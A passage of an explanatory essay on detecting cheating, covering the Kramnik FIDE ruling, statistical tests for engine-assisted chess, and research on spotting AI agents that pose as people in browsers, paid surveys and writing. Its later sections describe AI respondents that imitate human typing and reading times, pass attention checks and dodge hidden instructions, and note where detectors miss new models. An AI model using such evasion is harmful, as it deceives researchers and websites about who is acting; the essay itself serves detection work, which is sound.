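The Management Board's complaint also described the posts' effects on players. The Czech grandmaster David Navara reported trouble sleeping and concentrating, panic attacks, a drop of 68 rating points and, in June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. Friends of Naroditsky, a popular streamer whom Kramnik had repeatedly accused or questioned, described him as deeply distressed and obsessed with proving his innocence. ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) quotes Naroditsky as saying in his last livestream that when he started doing well,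 "people assume the worst of intentions".

Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology report found that he died of an accidental overdose, according to ABC News. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death for context and said it was not suggesting that the accusations caused it. Kramnik denies any connection.

### Kramnik's defence and the ruling

Kramnik told the chamber that he had accused nobody. He said he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, which FIDE and Chess.com never carried out. According to Kramnik, "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event in general, and he could not be responsible for what other people read into his posts. He said Naroditsky, Nakamura and Navara had insulted or slandered him and he had only defended himself. He denied accusing Navara of cheating, and argued that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his own distress.

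Kramnik attacked the experts as well, calling Regan biased and the work of Smerdon and Rosenthal flawed or fabricated. His most substantial objection was that they had tested winning streaks, whereas he studies "overperforming streaks". He said that his statistics were reliable and that he was willing to submit them for independent review, but he refused to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions, saying it had no jurisdiction.

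The chamber gave Kramnik the benefit of the doubt about his method. It found that the experts could not definitively prove the method unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed its components and they had only parts of it to work from. FIDE says in its summary of the decision that the proceedings were not meant to settle whether the method was scientifically valid.

All three members found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found that he had violated other players' dignity, committed psychological abuse, made unjustified and reckless accusations of cheating, and failed to cooperate with the investigation. The chamber banned him from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. It rejected the Fair Play Commission's request for a fine on top of a ban,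 because it read the rules as allowing only one main penalty.

The majority dismissed three charges, which concerned integrity, accountability and harm to reputations. On integrity, it noted that Kramnik had offered to cooperate with FIDE's work against cheating and that nothing had come of the offer. It also thought that any players whose reputations had suffered would have to bring the claim themselves.

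The dissents went in opposite directions. Alan Borda would have convicted Kramnik on all three dismissed charges, but did not think the failure to cooperate had been proved. Khaled Arfa, who chaired the chamber, would have acquitted him of five charges, including both charges about accusations. Arfa thought that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, just as Carlsen did not make one by leaving a tournament without a word. He also thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, because other leading players had publicly complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday.

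The majority accepted that nobody had shown Kramnik's method to be unreliable, but convicted him partly because the method was unvalidated. These positions are compatible, despite Arfa's objection that they seem inconsistent, which is his best point. An accuser needs good reason to trust a method before using it against named people, and there is no such reason if nobody has been able to check the method. The question of what counts as an accusation is closer. A single table of results may well be neutral, but a list of players under the heading "Cheating Tuesdays" is hard to read as anything except an accusation.

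Kramnik appealed within days, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). He then took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости, 2026, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*). No ruling appears to be public yet. He has also gone to the civil courts. *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE* (Schulz, 2025) reported one Swiss suit in December 2025, before the ban. In September 2026 Kramnik said he had sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

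### What would make the method testable?

Kramnik may be right that the experts tested something different from what he measures. In one post he pointed to a record of 66-7-5 over five hours. Rosenthal would not count that as a streak, because it includes at least five losses. The result could still be extraordinary given the players' ratings, and that could be tested, but Kramnik would have to define "overperforming" exactly.

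The definition would need to specify the minimum length of a run, the rating used for each player, and how large a surplus counts as suspicious. Kramnik would also need to say which players and games he searched. Nakamura's record alone contains about 1.6 billion unbroken runs of games, most of them overlapping. Long sessions contain more runs, so the search is bound to pick out people who play a lot. The chamber similarly said that his approach inevitably targeted players who stream long sequences of games.

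With a fixed definition, anyone could measure the false positive rate by running the method on simulated honest records, as Rosenthal did for his own streaks. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires records of known cheats. Chess.com has many in its closed accounts, but only of the cheats it caught.

A method for continuous monitoring must also allow for repeated checks. Turk and Polson's test does this by imagining a gambler who starts with one euro and bets on how the player will perform, at odds that would be fair if the player were honest. Against an honest player, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 euros is at most 1%. An analyst who flags the player at 100 euros can therefore check after every game and still have a false positive rate of no more than 1%. Turk and Polson's version bets on patterns in the moves, and when they calibrated it to Magnus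 Carlsen's accuracy, it did not flag play at world-champion level. The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the starting point in advance, so it would not cover someone who first found a streak and then began the betting at its first game.

Full publication may not be necessary. Anti-cheating teams have a reason for secrecy, since cheats can adapt to a published test. The chamber said that, unlike Kramnik, the people behind other detection systems don't publish data on named individuals, but Chess.com did so in its 2022 report on Niemann. Instead of publishing the test, Kramnik or Chess.com could give a finished program to an independent examiner, who could run it on a mixture of honest and dishonest records without telling the developer which were which. The examiner could then publish both error rates and keep the program secret.

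## What happens when the machine is consulted only a few times?

Suppose a player rated about 2100 enters a nine-round tournament and makes 30 moves per game that count for analysis. An honest player of that strength would match the engine on about 135 of the 270 moves, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{270 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 8.2$. To reach a z-score of 5, a cheat needs about 41 extra matches. If each consultation raises the chance of a match from 50% to 100%, it adds half a match on average, so the cheat needs about 82 consultations, or about nine a game. Three consultations a game give a z-score of only about 1.6, which one honest player in 20 would reach by luck.

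This arithmetic treats all positions as equally hard, which understates the evidence of cheating. If a fifth of positions have an obvious best move, as Regan supposes in his guide for arbiters, a cheat would not consult the engine there. In the rest, a 2100-rated player finds the engine's move about 37.5% of the time, so each consultation adds 0.625 matches on average, and the standard deviation drops to 7.1. Three consultations a game now put the match count 2.4 standard deviations above expectation. If cheats consult the engine only in positions where they had a 20% chance of finding its move unaided, the figure is about 3.1. Regan's correction for dependence between moves lowers that to 2.6 or 2.8.

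Other omissions could push the score either way. Regan also tests the size of a player's errors, so an engine move that replaces a serious mistake in a hard position could raise the score. The score could fall if the cheat uses a different engine from the analyst's or, as Time mentions, plays the engine's fourth or fifth choice.

Regan told the magazine that, as a general rule, he could catch someone who cheats three times a game over nine games, but that a player who cheats once or twice a game could gain an advantage without being noticed. He probably means catching the player at the lower threshold of 2.50, which counts only alongside other evidence, rather than at FIDE's threshold of 5.00. Even if the player could never have found any of the 27 moves alone, the score would average about 3.5 after the correction. In a 2012 letter in ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect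 cheating in chess*, he wrote that "one-move helps won't show up" in his analyses.

Regan also said that he would discover any pattern of cheating in the long run. In the coin model, the average z-score reaches 5.00 after about 83 games with three consultations a game, and after 750 games with one. But one consultation a game raises the matching rate by only 1.7 percentage points, about as much as being 105 rating points stronger. Over hundreds of games, an honest player whose outdated rating was about 105 points too low would build up the same z-score. The cheat's rating will also rise with the extra wins, which raises the expected number of matches.

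### What a few engine moves are worth

A few engine moves can help a weak player a lot. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had the engine Stockfish play both sides at a strength of 1500 and let a full-strength version, set to 3190, replace a few of White's moves. Keren averaged the scores over a million games for each replacement policy. Without help, White averaged about 0.515.

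The helper chose when to step in by one of three methods. The simplest was to choose at random. In the second, the helper compared the expected result after the strong engine's move with the expected result after the weak engine's usual moves, and stepped in when the difference passed a fixed threshold. With one intervention allowed, the best threshold was about a fifth of a point. In the third, the helper also estimated how much it could gain by waiting for a better moment, and stepped in only if waiting looked worse. Keren tried the third method with one and two interventions.

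The last two columns below come from the coin model at the start of this section.

| Engine moves per game | Score, random moments | Score, fixed threshold | Score, looking ahead | z-score after nine games | Games to reach 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 | 0.5 | 750 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 | 1.1 | 188 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – | 1.6 | 83 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – | 2.2 | 47 |

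By the Elo formula, a player rated about 150 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.705, and a player rated about 265 points above has an expected score of 0.822. With one well-timed move in each of nine games, White would score about 6.3 points instead of 4.6. The z-score would be about 0.5, and nearly three in ten honest players exceed that.

The timing of engine help matters more than the number of engine moves. Five engine moves at random points raise the score only to 0.585, less than one well-chosen move does. Keren's helper watches the whole game and has data on how weak players tend to continue, while a player who leaves to check a phone has to guess when to go. An accomplice who follows the game with an engine is therefore probably much more valuable than a phone.

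These gains are probably upper limits for people. Keren compared the engine games with Lichess games between people rated 1500 to 1520, and found that people are worse at turning an advantage into points. He suggests subtracting about 0.08, so cheating on one move would give an expected score of 0.63, or about 90 rating points. That deduction seems too small for a cheat who uses several engine moves and builds a big lead. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, engines averaged 0.81 and people 0.64. Keren also didn't test stronger players, who make fewer large mistakes for an engine to prevent.

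### Players who cheated by arrangement

Experiments suggest that cheating has drawbacks for people that it doesn't have for engines. Von Hippel's *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* describes an online tournament, run with David Smerdon, in which eight players rated 1700 to 2300 played 56 games. Before a round, the organisers told some players that they would be cheats, then sent them Stockfish's suggestions at moments the organisers thought critical. The cheats could ignore the suggestions. Afterwards, players could accuse their opponents. A correct accusation earned a point, a false one lost a point, and an accused cheat lost 1.5 points. The prize money depended on the total.

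In an interview summarised in PedroPinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, Smerdon reported that the cheats played worse than usual on their own moves because they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. This would reduce their gain and z-score. In the worked example, however, cancelling the trace of three consultations a game would require about 13 or 14 fewer engine matches on the other 243 moves. A player would have to play some 350 points below strength for that to happen, so distraction probably hides only part of the trace.

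Opponents were poor at detecting engine use. Their accusations were correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of engine moves did not affect how suspicious they were. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, and Smerdon suspects that players were blaming someone else for their own bad play.

He and von Hippel then put games from the tournament into an online survey. Each participant judged seven games, with engine evaluations and a graph of the time spent on each move. The organisers balanced the honest and dishonest games. Among more than 4,000 people with verified ratings, about 54% of judgments were correct, rising to only 58% among players with over ten years' experience. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven. After more than 10,000 people had taken part, 45 had perfect scores. Random guessing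 would have produced about 78, though some of the 10,000 may not have finished.

An opponent's complaint adds little support to a borderline z-score. A complaint that is right 69% of the time when half the games are dishonest multiplies the odds of cheating by about 2.2. If one player in 10,000 cheats, the complaint raises the probability that the accused player cheated to only about one in 4,500.

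*Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, by Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, describes a Spanish experiment in which 24 men rated 2100 to 2500 played two-game matches without knowing whether their opponents had help. Some had no engine, some could use one throughout, and some could ask three times a game for the best move and an evaluation of the position. Players assumed that everyone was playing under the same conditions, so those without help almost never suspected their opponents, while those with engines were more suspicious.

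Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García report in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* that the players with unlimited help won every game except one, which was a draw. Those with three consultations felt they had no sizable advantage, although they expected to use the help much better after 200 or 300 games. The paper gives no scores for this group, so their impression is hard to compare with Keren's 0.838. The groups were small, and some players saved their consultations for positions that were already going wrong.

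Players found the engine's evaluation more useful than its move, which was often confusing without the follow-up. This makes detection harder, because a player who learns only that the position is winning and then finds the right move alone will match the engine less often than one who copies its move each time. But some players did copy moves that they said they would never choose in a real game, and a good model of human play could pick out those moves.

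### Matches in unlikely places

Regan's z-score for matching depends on the number of matches, not on which positions they came in. Suppose an honest player finds the engine's move 90% of the time in an easy position and 10% of the time in a hard one. The expected number of matches across the two positions is one. A player who finds only the easy move has one match, and so does a player who finds only the hard one. Both have a z-score of zero, though an honest player has an 81% chance of the first result and only a 1% chance of the second.

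Turk and Polson prove the general version. Shuffling a player's matches and errors among the positions of a game doesn't change the z-score, because the model's expectations depend on the positions, which stay in order, and the totals stay the same. Kramnik also complains that averages hide selective help, and World Chess' *Vladimir Kramnik Publishes Part Two Of His Fair Play Detection Methodology* reports his proposal to give measures such as blunder rate and play in time scrambles their own benchmarks. Each additional benchmark is another that an honest player can fail by chance.

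Turk and Polson instead treat a game as a path, a line that moves as the difficulty of the positions and the quality of the moves change. Their main statistic, the Lévy area, measures how much the line loops in one direction:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}\,q_t - c_t\,q_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the difficulty of the position before the player's move $t$, and $q_t$ is the quality of that move. Suppose the difficulty over three moves is 0, 1, 0. If the only good move is the third, just after the hard position, the area is +0.5. If it is the first, the area is −0.5. In Turk and Polson's simulations, honest games averaged an area of about −0.01, and games with moderate help averaged 0.21. The standard deviation was about 0.40 in both groups, so a single game is weak evidence.

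If the good move comes in the hard position itself, the area is zero. A cheat who consults an engine in a hard position normally plays its move immediately, whereas the simulated cheats improved one move later. The full test uses six areas, one of which pairs difficulty with the running count of engine matches and so could respond to help in the hard position itself. In the simulation where Turk and Polson checked, the other five areas added almost nothing. Honest players may also improve just after a hard position, because someone who has calculated a long line can play the next few moves accurately from memory.

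Turk and Polson created cheats that Regan's test can't detect by taking simulated games at about Carlsen's level and moving the best moves to the hardest positions. Their own test caught 61% of these cheats within 40 games. It isn't clear why anybody would cheat like this, though, because it doesn't reduce the player's average error. To keep the totals unchanged, the player must make as many extra mistakes in easy positions as the engine prevents in hard ones. The cheat would gain only if the extra mistakes came where they hardly affected the result, such as in positions that were already won.

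### Checking after every game

To combine evidence across games, Turk and Polson use the imaginary gambler who bets against the player's honesty. They call the gambler's running total an e-process. After each game, they calculate the chance that an honest game would look at least as unusual and convert it into a multiplier for the gambler's money. A chance of 0.5 multiplies the money by 0.64, and a chance of 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45. The average multiplier for honest games is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 times the stake when the player is honest is at most 1%.

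In one simulated match, two very unusual games each multiplied the money by about 18, while most of the others reduced it. The total passed 100 at the tenth game.

A lifetime false positive rate of 1% is still high for a federation, since it allows up to 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 honest players. FIDE's in-person threshold implies a rate of one in 3.5 million. To lower the limit to that rate, the organiser would have to wait until the money reached 3.5 million times the stake, which would take about 48 games instead of 15 against the most heavily assisted players in the simulation. The guarantee also assumes that the reference games represent the player's current honest play, so a teenager who has improved since those games could set off the alarm.

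The simulated matches lasted up to 60 games, with 40 analysed moves in each. Turk and Polson varied the strength of the help on a scale from 0 to 1. The test caught 0.8% of cheats at a strength of 0.15, 2.5% at 0.30, 46% at 0.50, and 98% at 0.70, usually after about 14 games. It flagged none of 400 honest players.

They also simulated a cheat who takes help on a fixed number of moves per game. Over 40 games, the order-based test caught almost nobody who took help on five or fewer moves, 15% of those who took it on eight and 79% of those who took it on twelve. A plain count of matches might do better against cheats who take the least help. In the coin model, five consultations a game over 40 games produce 100 extra matches among 1,600 moves. The standard deviation is 20, so the z-score averages 5.0 before the correction for dependence. The order-based test is most useful against a cheat who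 hides the extra matches by playing worse on other moves.

Turk and Polson recommend combining a test of averages with an order-based test. They scored each test by the chance that a randomly chosen assisted game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a cheat who takes a little help on every move, the test of averages scored 1.00, the order-based test 0.59 and the combined test 0.99. Against a cheat who rearranges moves, they scored 0.49, 0.95 and 0.94 respectively.

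All the players were synthetic, including the ones who stood in for Carlsen. Turk and Polson wrote a formula for how quality depends on difficulty, with one term for honest play and another for help, and they test for the difference between the two. The simulations show that the test can detect this pattern despite realistic noise, but they can't show that real cheats produce it. Turk and Polson suggest adding known engine moves to real games as the next step, and warn that passing the test is not evidence of innocence.

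### Programs that imitate people

Regan's test and the order-based one would both benefit from a better model of which moves people find hard. Maia, a program from 2020, learned from online games to predict human moves, with a separate neural network for each rating band. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest successor, Maia-3. On 884,049 positions from online blitz games, Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

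Part of the improvement comes from using more than the current position. Maia-3 also takes in the preceding positions. *Otter* (2026) adds the players' clock times and the history of the game, and reaches 55.2% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a version that has only the position. These figures can't be compared with Maia-3's because the test games were different. Regan's 2024 slides list thinking time as something to add to his own model, though many games have no record of it.

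A model that identifies the moves people rarely find could make even one consultation a game detectable. Suppose that in 30 of the 270 positions, players of the cheat's rating find the engine's move only 2% of the time. An honest player would find fewer than one of the 30 on average. A cheat who took one engine move a game, always in one of these positions, would find at least nine, which an honest player would do about once in 200 million tries.

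The calculation depends on the 2% being right. If the true chance is 10%, an honest player will find nine or more about once in 500 tries. Such an error is realistic, since Regan's earlier model gave a probability of practically zero to a rook move that people played 10% of the time. The 57.1% measures how often the move Maia-3 rates most likely is the one the person played, not whether its small probabilities are accurate. A cheat can also avoid the trap by asking for help in positions of ordinary difficulty.

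Researchers have also built models of individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on one person's games adds four or five percentage points of accuracy but takes at least 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of about 1.9 points from only 20 games. An investigator could use such a model to check whether a suspicious game resembles the player's usual play. This won't help against someone who has always cheated, because the model will have learned from the assisted games.

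The same programs are useful to cheats. In 2013 a reader of Regan's blog post *Littlewood's Law* imagined a player called Bob who trains a program on his own games, sets it slightly stronger than himself and raises the setting slowly. Regan replied that an undeveloped part of his own model could do this, producing a "Randomized Bob+200". If Bob always played the program's most likely human move, he would be too predictable, because real players choose the move Maia-3 rates most likely only 57% of the time. He could avoid this by choosing moves at random in proportion to the program's probabilities.

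By Regan's figures, playing 200 points above one's rating raises the matching rate by about three percentage points. Bob would gain eight or nine matches over the 270 moves of the worked example, which gives a z-score of about 1. He would score about 76% against players of his own rating, and the program would have chosen every move.

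## Can behaviour reveal an AI agent acting as a person online?

Behaviour can reveal most of today's AI agents, as long as their operators don't know how the detector works. In controlled studies, classifiers have distinguished agents from people almost perfectly by how they click, type and scroll. Detection is much harder when a person passes on a machine's answers or rewrites its text, because the person then does the clicking and typing. These detectors have no baseline as good as an Elo rating, so each relies on a substitute, and its error rates are unreliable if the substitute is poor.

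### Clicks without a hand

Websites have long sorted their visitors into people and bots, meaning scripts that repeat fixed steps. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, asked where an AI agent fits in such a system. They took their human data from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They simulated 5,000 bot sessions and recorded 1,025 sessions in which the language model Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a popular program that lets software control a browser. Claude's tasks included logging in, filling in forms and reading Wikipedia.

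Researchers trained four classifiers on only people and bots, then tested them on agents. A neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a transformer designed for tabular data 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, 30.0%. XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, classified every agent as a bot. The researchers then added "agent" as a third category and included agent sessions in the training data. After that, three types of classifier, each run ten times, made no mistakes about agents.

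Choudhary and colleagues blame the original failure on the lack of a category for agents. But the new classifiers had that third category and were also trained on examples of agents for the first time. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-way classifier trained with agents labelled as bots would classify them as bots. The better detection therefore probably comes from the new examples, though a third category is useful to an online shop that wants to admit shopping agents and block scrapers.

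The researchers expected to recognise agents by their rhythm, since an agent pauses while its language model decides what to do and then acts in a burst. They tested four measures of this rhythm but could drop them all without missing an agent. Two other measures were enough: how many mouse movements the browser registered per second, and how much the length of the clicks varied. A person using a mouse makes many small movements and then a click of unpredictable length. Playwright issues the click directly, with few or no movements before it, and its clicks all last about the same time. Disguising the cursor's path therefore didn't help. The researchers tried four disguises, including replaying movements recorded from real people, and the classifier caught all 1,274 disguised sessions.

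If Playwright produces the signal, an ordinary Playwright script should produce it too. The study can't show whether its classifiers would distinguish such a script from an agent, because the bots it used were simulated.

One classifier in the study relied solely on the straightness of the cursor's path. It had a perfect detection rate only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

### Other agents and other people

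Some agents control the mouse and keyboard through the operating system instead of using this kind of software, and Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to miss those. They expect it to work on agents that use other automation programs built on the same protocol, but they haven't tested that.

The human data are a bigger worry because people solving CAPTCHAs use only the mouse, while the agents also typed, scrolled and moved between pages. The classifiers still caught every agent after the researchers removed all measures related to typing and scrolling, but the number of mouse movements per second also depends on the task. Someone reading a long article may not touch the mouse for a minute, someone on a phone has no cursor, and someone who navigates by keyboard can press a button without moving the mouse. The human sample includes no such people, so the classifiers could easily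 mistake them for agents.

Even for people who resemble the sample, the false positive rate is uncertain. One classifier's ten runs tested about 1,540 human sessions in total, about 154 per run, and flagged none. If the true rate were one in 500, that result would still occur about 5% of the time. At that rate, a website with a million sessions, 1,000 of them from agents, would flag about 2,000 human sessions along with the agent sessions.

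In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) partly addressed the CAPTCHA objection by giving people and agents the same tasks. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They recruited 56 students and ran seven agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, about 1,000 times each. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movement to tell the seven agents from each other and from people had an F1 score of 0.9994. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A classifier that used only technical details of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, scored 0.82.

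The agents behaved very differently from people. Several pasted text or filled in fields directly. Three pressed keys one at a time, with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds, whereas a person typing 60 words a minute leaves gaps of about 200 milliseconds. These differences mostly come from choices developers made without trying to hide anything, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. They also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's commercial system, which screens visitors for many websites. Cloudflare's system caught only one of the seven agents, but the comparison is a little unfair because their own classifier had trained on all seven.

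These studies compare a visitor's browsing with that of strangers doing a similar task, which is their closest substitute for a chess rating. This comparison makes no allowance for a visitor who types unusually fast or has a tremor. The 56 students are a narrow pool, and each repeated the tasks several times, so if Wang and colleagues divided their data by session, the classifier had already been trained on data from most of the people in its test. A shop with returning customers could compare each one with their own earlier visits, which would be much closer to a rating.

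These detectors also identify what operates the browser, which may not be what made the decision. A person typing in a chatbot's answers leaves human traces, while an agent booking the exact flight its user chose leaves machine traces.

### Which model is driving the browser?

Once a website knows that a visitor is an agent, it may be able to work out which language model is behind it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, and recorded only their actions and the timing. Every model used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its choices. A classifier's best F1 score at identifying a model was 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. Most models scored above 70% on every set of tasks and the worst result was 45%, while random guessing would give about 7%. The average score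 across the tasks was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 75% after a whole session.

Timing mattered most, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. This is compatible with the Munich finding that pauses were unnecessary, because agents that share a harness click in the same way. Their clicks therefore distinguish them from people but not from each other.

The identification depends heavily on the harness. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both restored the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Chess analysts have a milder version of this problem. Ivanov's z-score was lower when his moves were compared with Houdini's than with Rybka's, but it was still high.

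Here a library of labelled sessions takes the place of the rating, with entries for every combination of model and harness. A new model is missing until someone records its sessions. The researchers tested whether the classifier could at least tell that a model was unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most models, but below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks for Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest model to identify when it was in the library.

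### AI respondents in paid surveys

Social scientists often pay members of online panels to answer questionnaires. They use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch careless people and crude bots. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent, built with OpenAI's o4-mini, that passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. Each time, it played a character with a given age, income, education and home state. It remembered its earlier answers and imitated human reading times and typing. When a question told people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

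Like a chess cheat, the agent sometimes did too well. It knew 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistic for a typical person. But it adjusted its answers to the person it was playing, scoring 95.5% as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% as someone who had not finished high school. A respondent's reported education could serve the same purpose as a chess rating, if someone measured how many capitals people at each level know. However, a chess player has to earn a rating, whereas an impostor can report whatever education level fits its answers.

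A detector that uses only the answers can also pick up accidental differences in its test data. *Just Be Human*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI respondents by their cognitive biases, rebuilt the answering part of Westwood's system and created 200 characters. At least once, 84 of them answered "I don't know", which nobody in the human data had done. The researchers removed the option because their detector could otherwise have succeeded just by spotting that answer.

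Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first measured false positives by giving a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. They kept five tests that fewer than 2% of people and more than 40% of commercial agents failed. One looked for unusually fast or uniform typing and suspicious pasting. Another used a "reverse shibboleth", a question that machines can answer but people usually can't. Two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and the last was reCAPTCHA, an automated check for bots.

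Five of the 211 people (2.4%) failed at least one of these tests, as did every commercial agent given only simple instructions. The researchers then ran the survey on seven panels. The last column below subtracts the false positives, as Chess.com did for Titled Tuesday, on the assumption that the tests catch every agent.

| Panel | Failed at least one test | Estimated share of agents |
|---|---|---|
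| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| CloudResearch/MTurk | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The estimates could be too high, since people at home can paste text or look up answers, which is harder with a research assistant in the room. The researchers also chose the tests using the same 211 people, so the 2.4% is probably a little optimistic. Only five people failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.4%, and Prolific's result is not significantly different from the in-person one. The estimates could also be too low, because the tests caught only 67% of the runs in which a person helped Atlas. If every agent were that hard to catch, the estimate for Prolific would rise to 5.6%.

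Some apparent bots are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman traced bot-like answers to people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for money.

A Prolific-funded study found fewer agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. The trial was too small to rule out a 2% false positive rate, but the main study does, since a tool with that rate would have flagged about 2% of the responses even if people had completed them all. Westwood, who declined to join the study, objects that Prolific has a financial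 stake and that outsiders can't test its tool. The MTurk figure may be lower partly because the study used only participants with high approval ratings.

People who use a chatbot to help with their answers are probably more common than agents, but estimates vary widely. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% said they used AI for open-ended questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), only 6% of participants said they used it to generate or choose answers, and 73% reported no use at all. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. These figures measure different things, and copying a question doesn't prove that anyone sent it to a chatbot. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI help shows in patterns across a person's whole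 set of answers as well as in single ones, which is promising because many answers provide better evidence than one.

### The error rates of text detectors

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on human-written essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces the results. The detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, but they wrongly labelled as AI-generated more than half of the essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

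The misclassified essays had low perplexity, meaning that a language model found their words easy to predict. Much AI text has low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. A chess test that ignored players' ratings would similarly mistake strong players for engines. After ChatGPT improved the essays' word choices, the detectors flagged fewer of them as AI-written.

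*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors and people mistake autistic writing for AI.

The best detectors now mislabel far less human writing as AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on texts from 24 datasets. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but others have found similar results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for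 Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found that an earlier version of Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its rival GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

A detector that wrongly flags none of 9,687 human texts could still have a false positive rate of about one in 3,200. To show that a detector is as strict as FIDE's online threshold, a tester would need to run it on about 280,000 human texts without a false positive. A low average rate can also hide a higher rate among non-native writers, just as in chess it can hide a higher rate among the few players whose ratings are outdated.

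Detectors can fail suddenly when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and trained their own detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, compared with more than 99% of those by the model before it. The deployed version of Pangram also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

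Keeping a separate detector for each model doesn't solve the problem. Run together, all 23 detectors caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. That rate would have been 21% if their errors had been independent. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

### People who edit machine text

Detectors work best on text written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, but much writing is a mix of the two. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after an AI had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts. Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule the detector applies. Desai and colleagues label any AI-polished text in their data as AI prose, even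 if the AI changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies that label only above a certain amount of editing.

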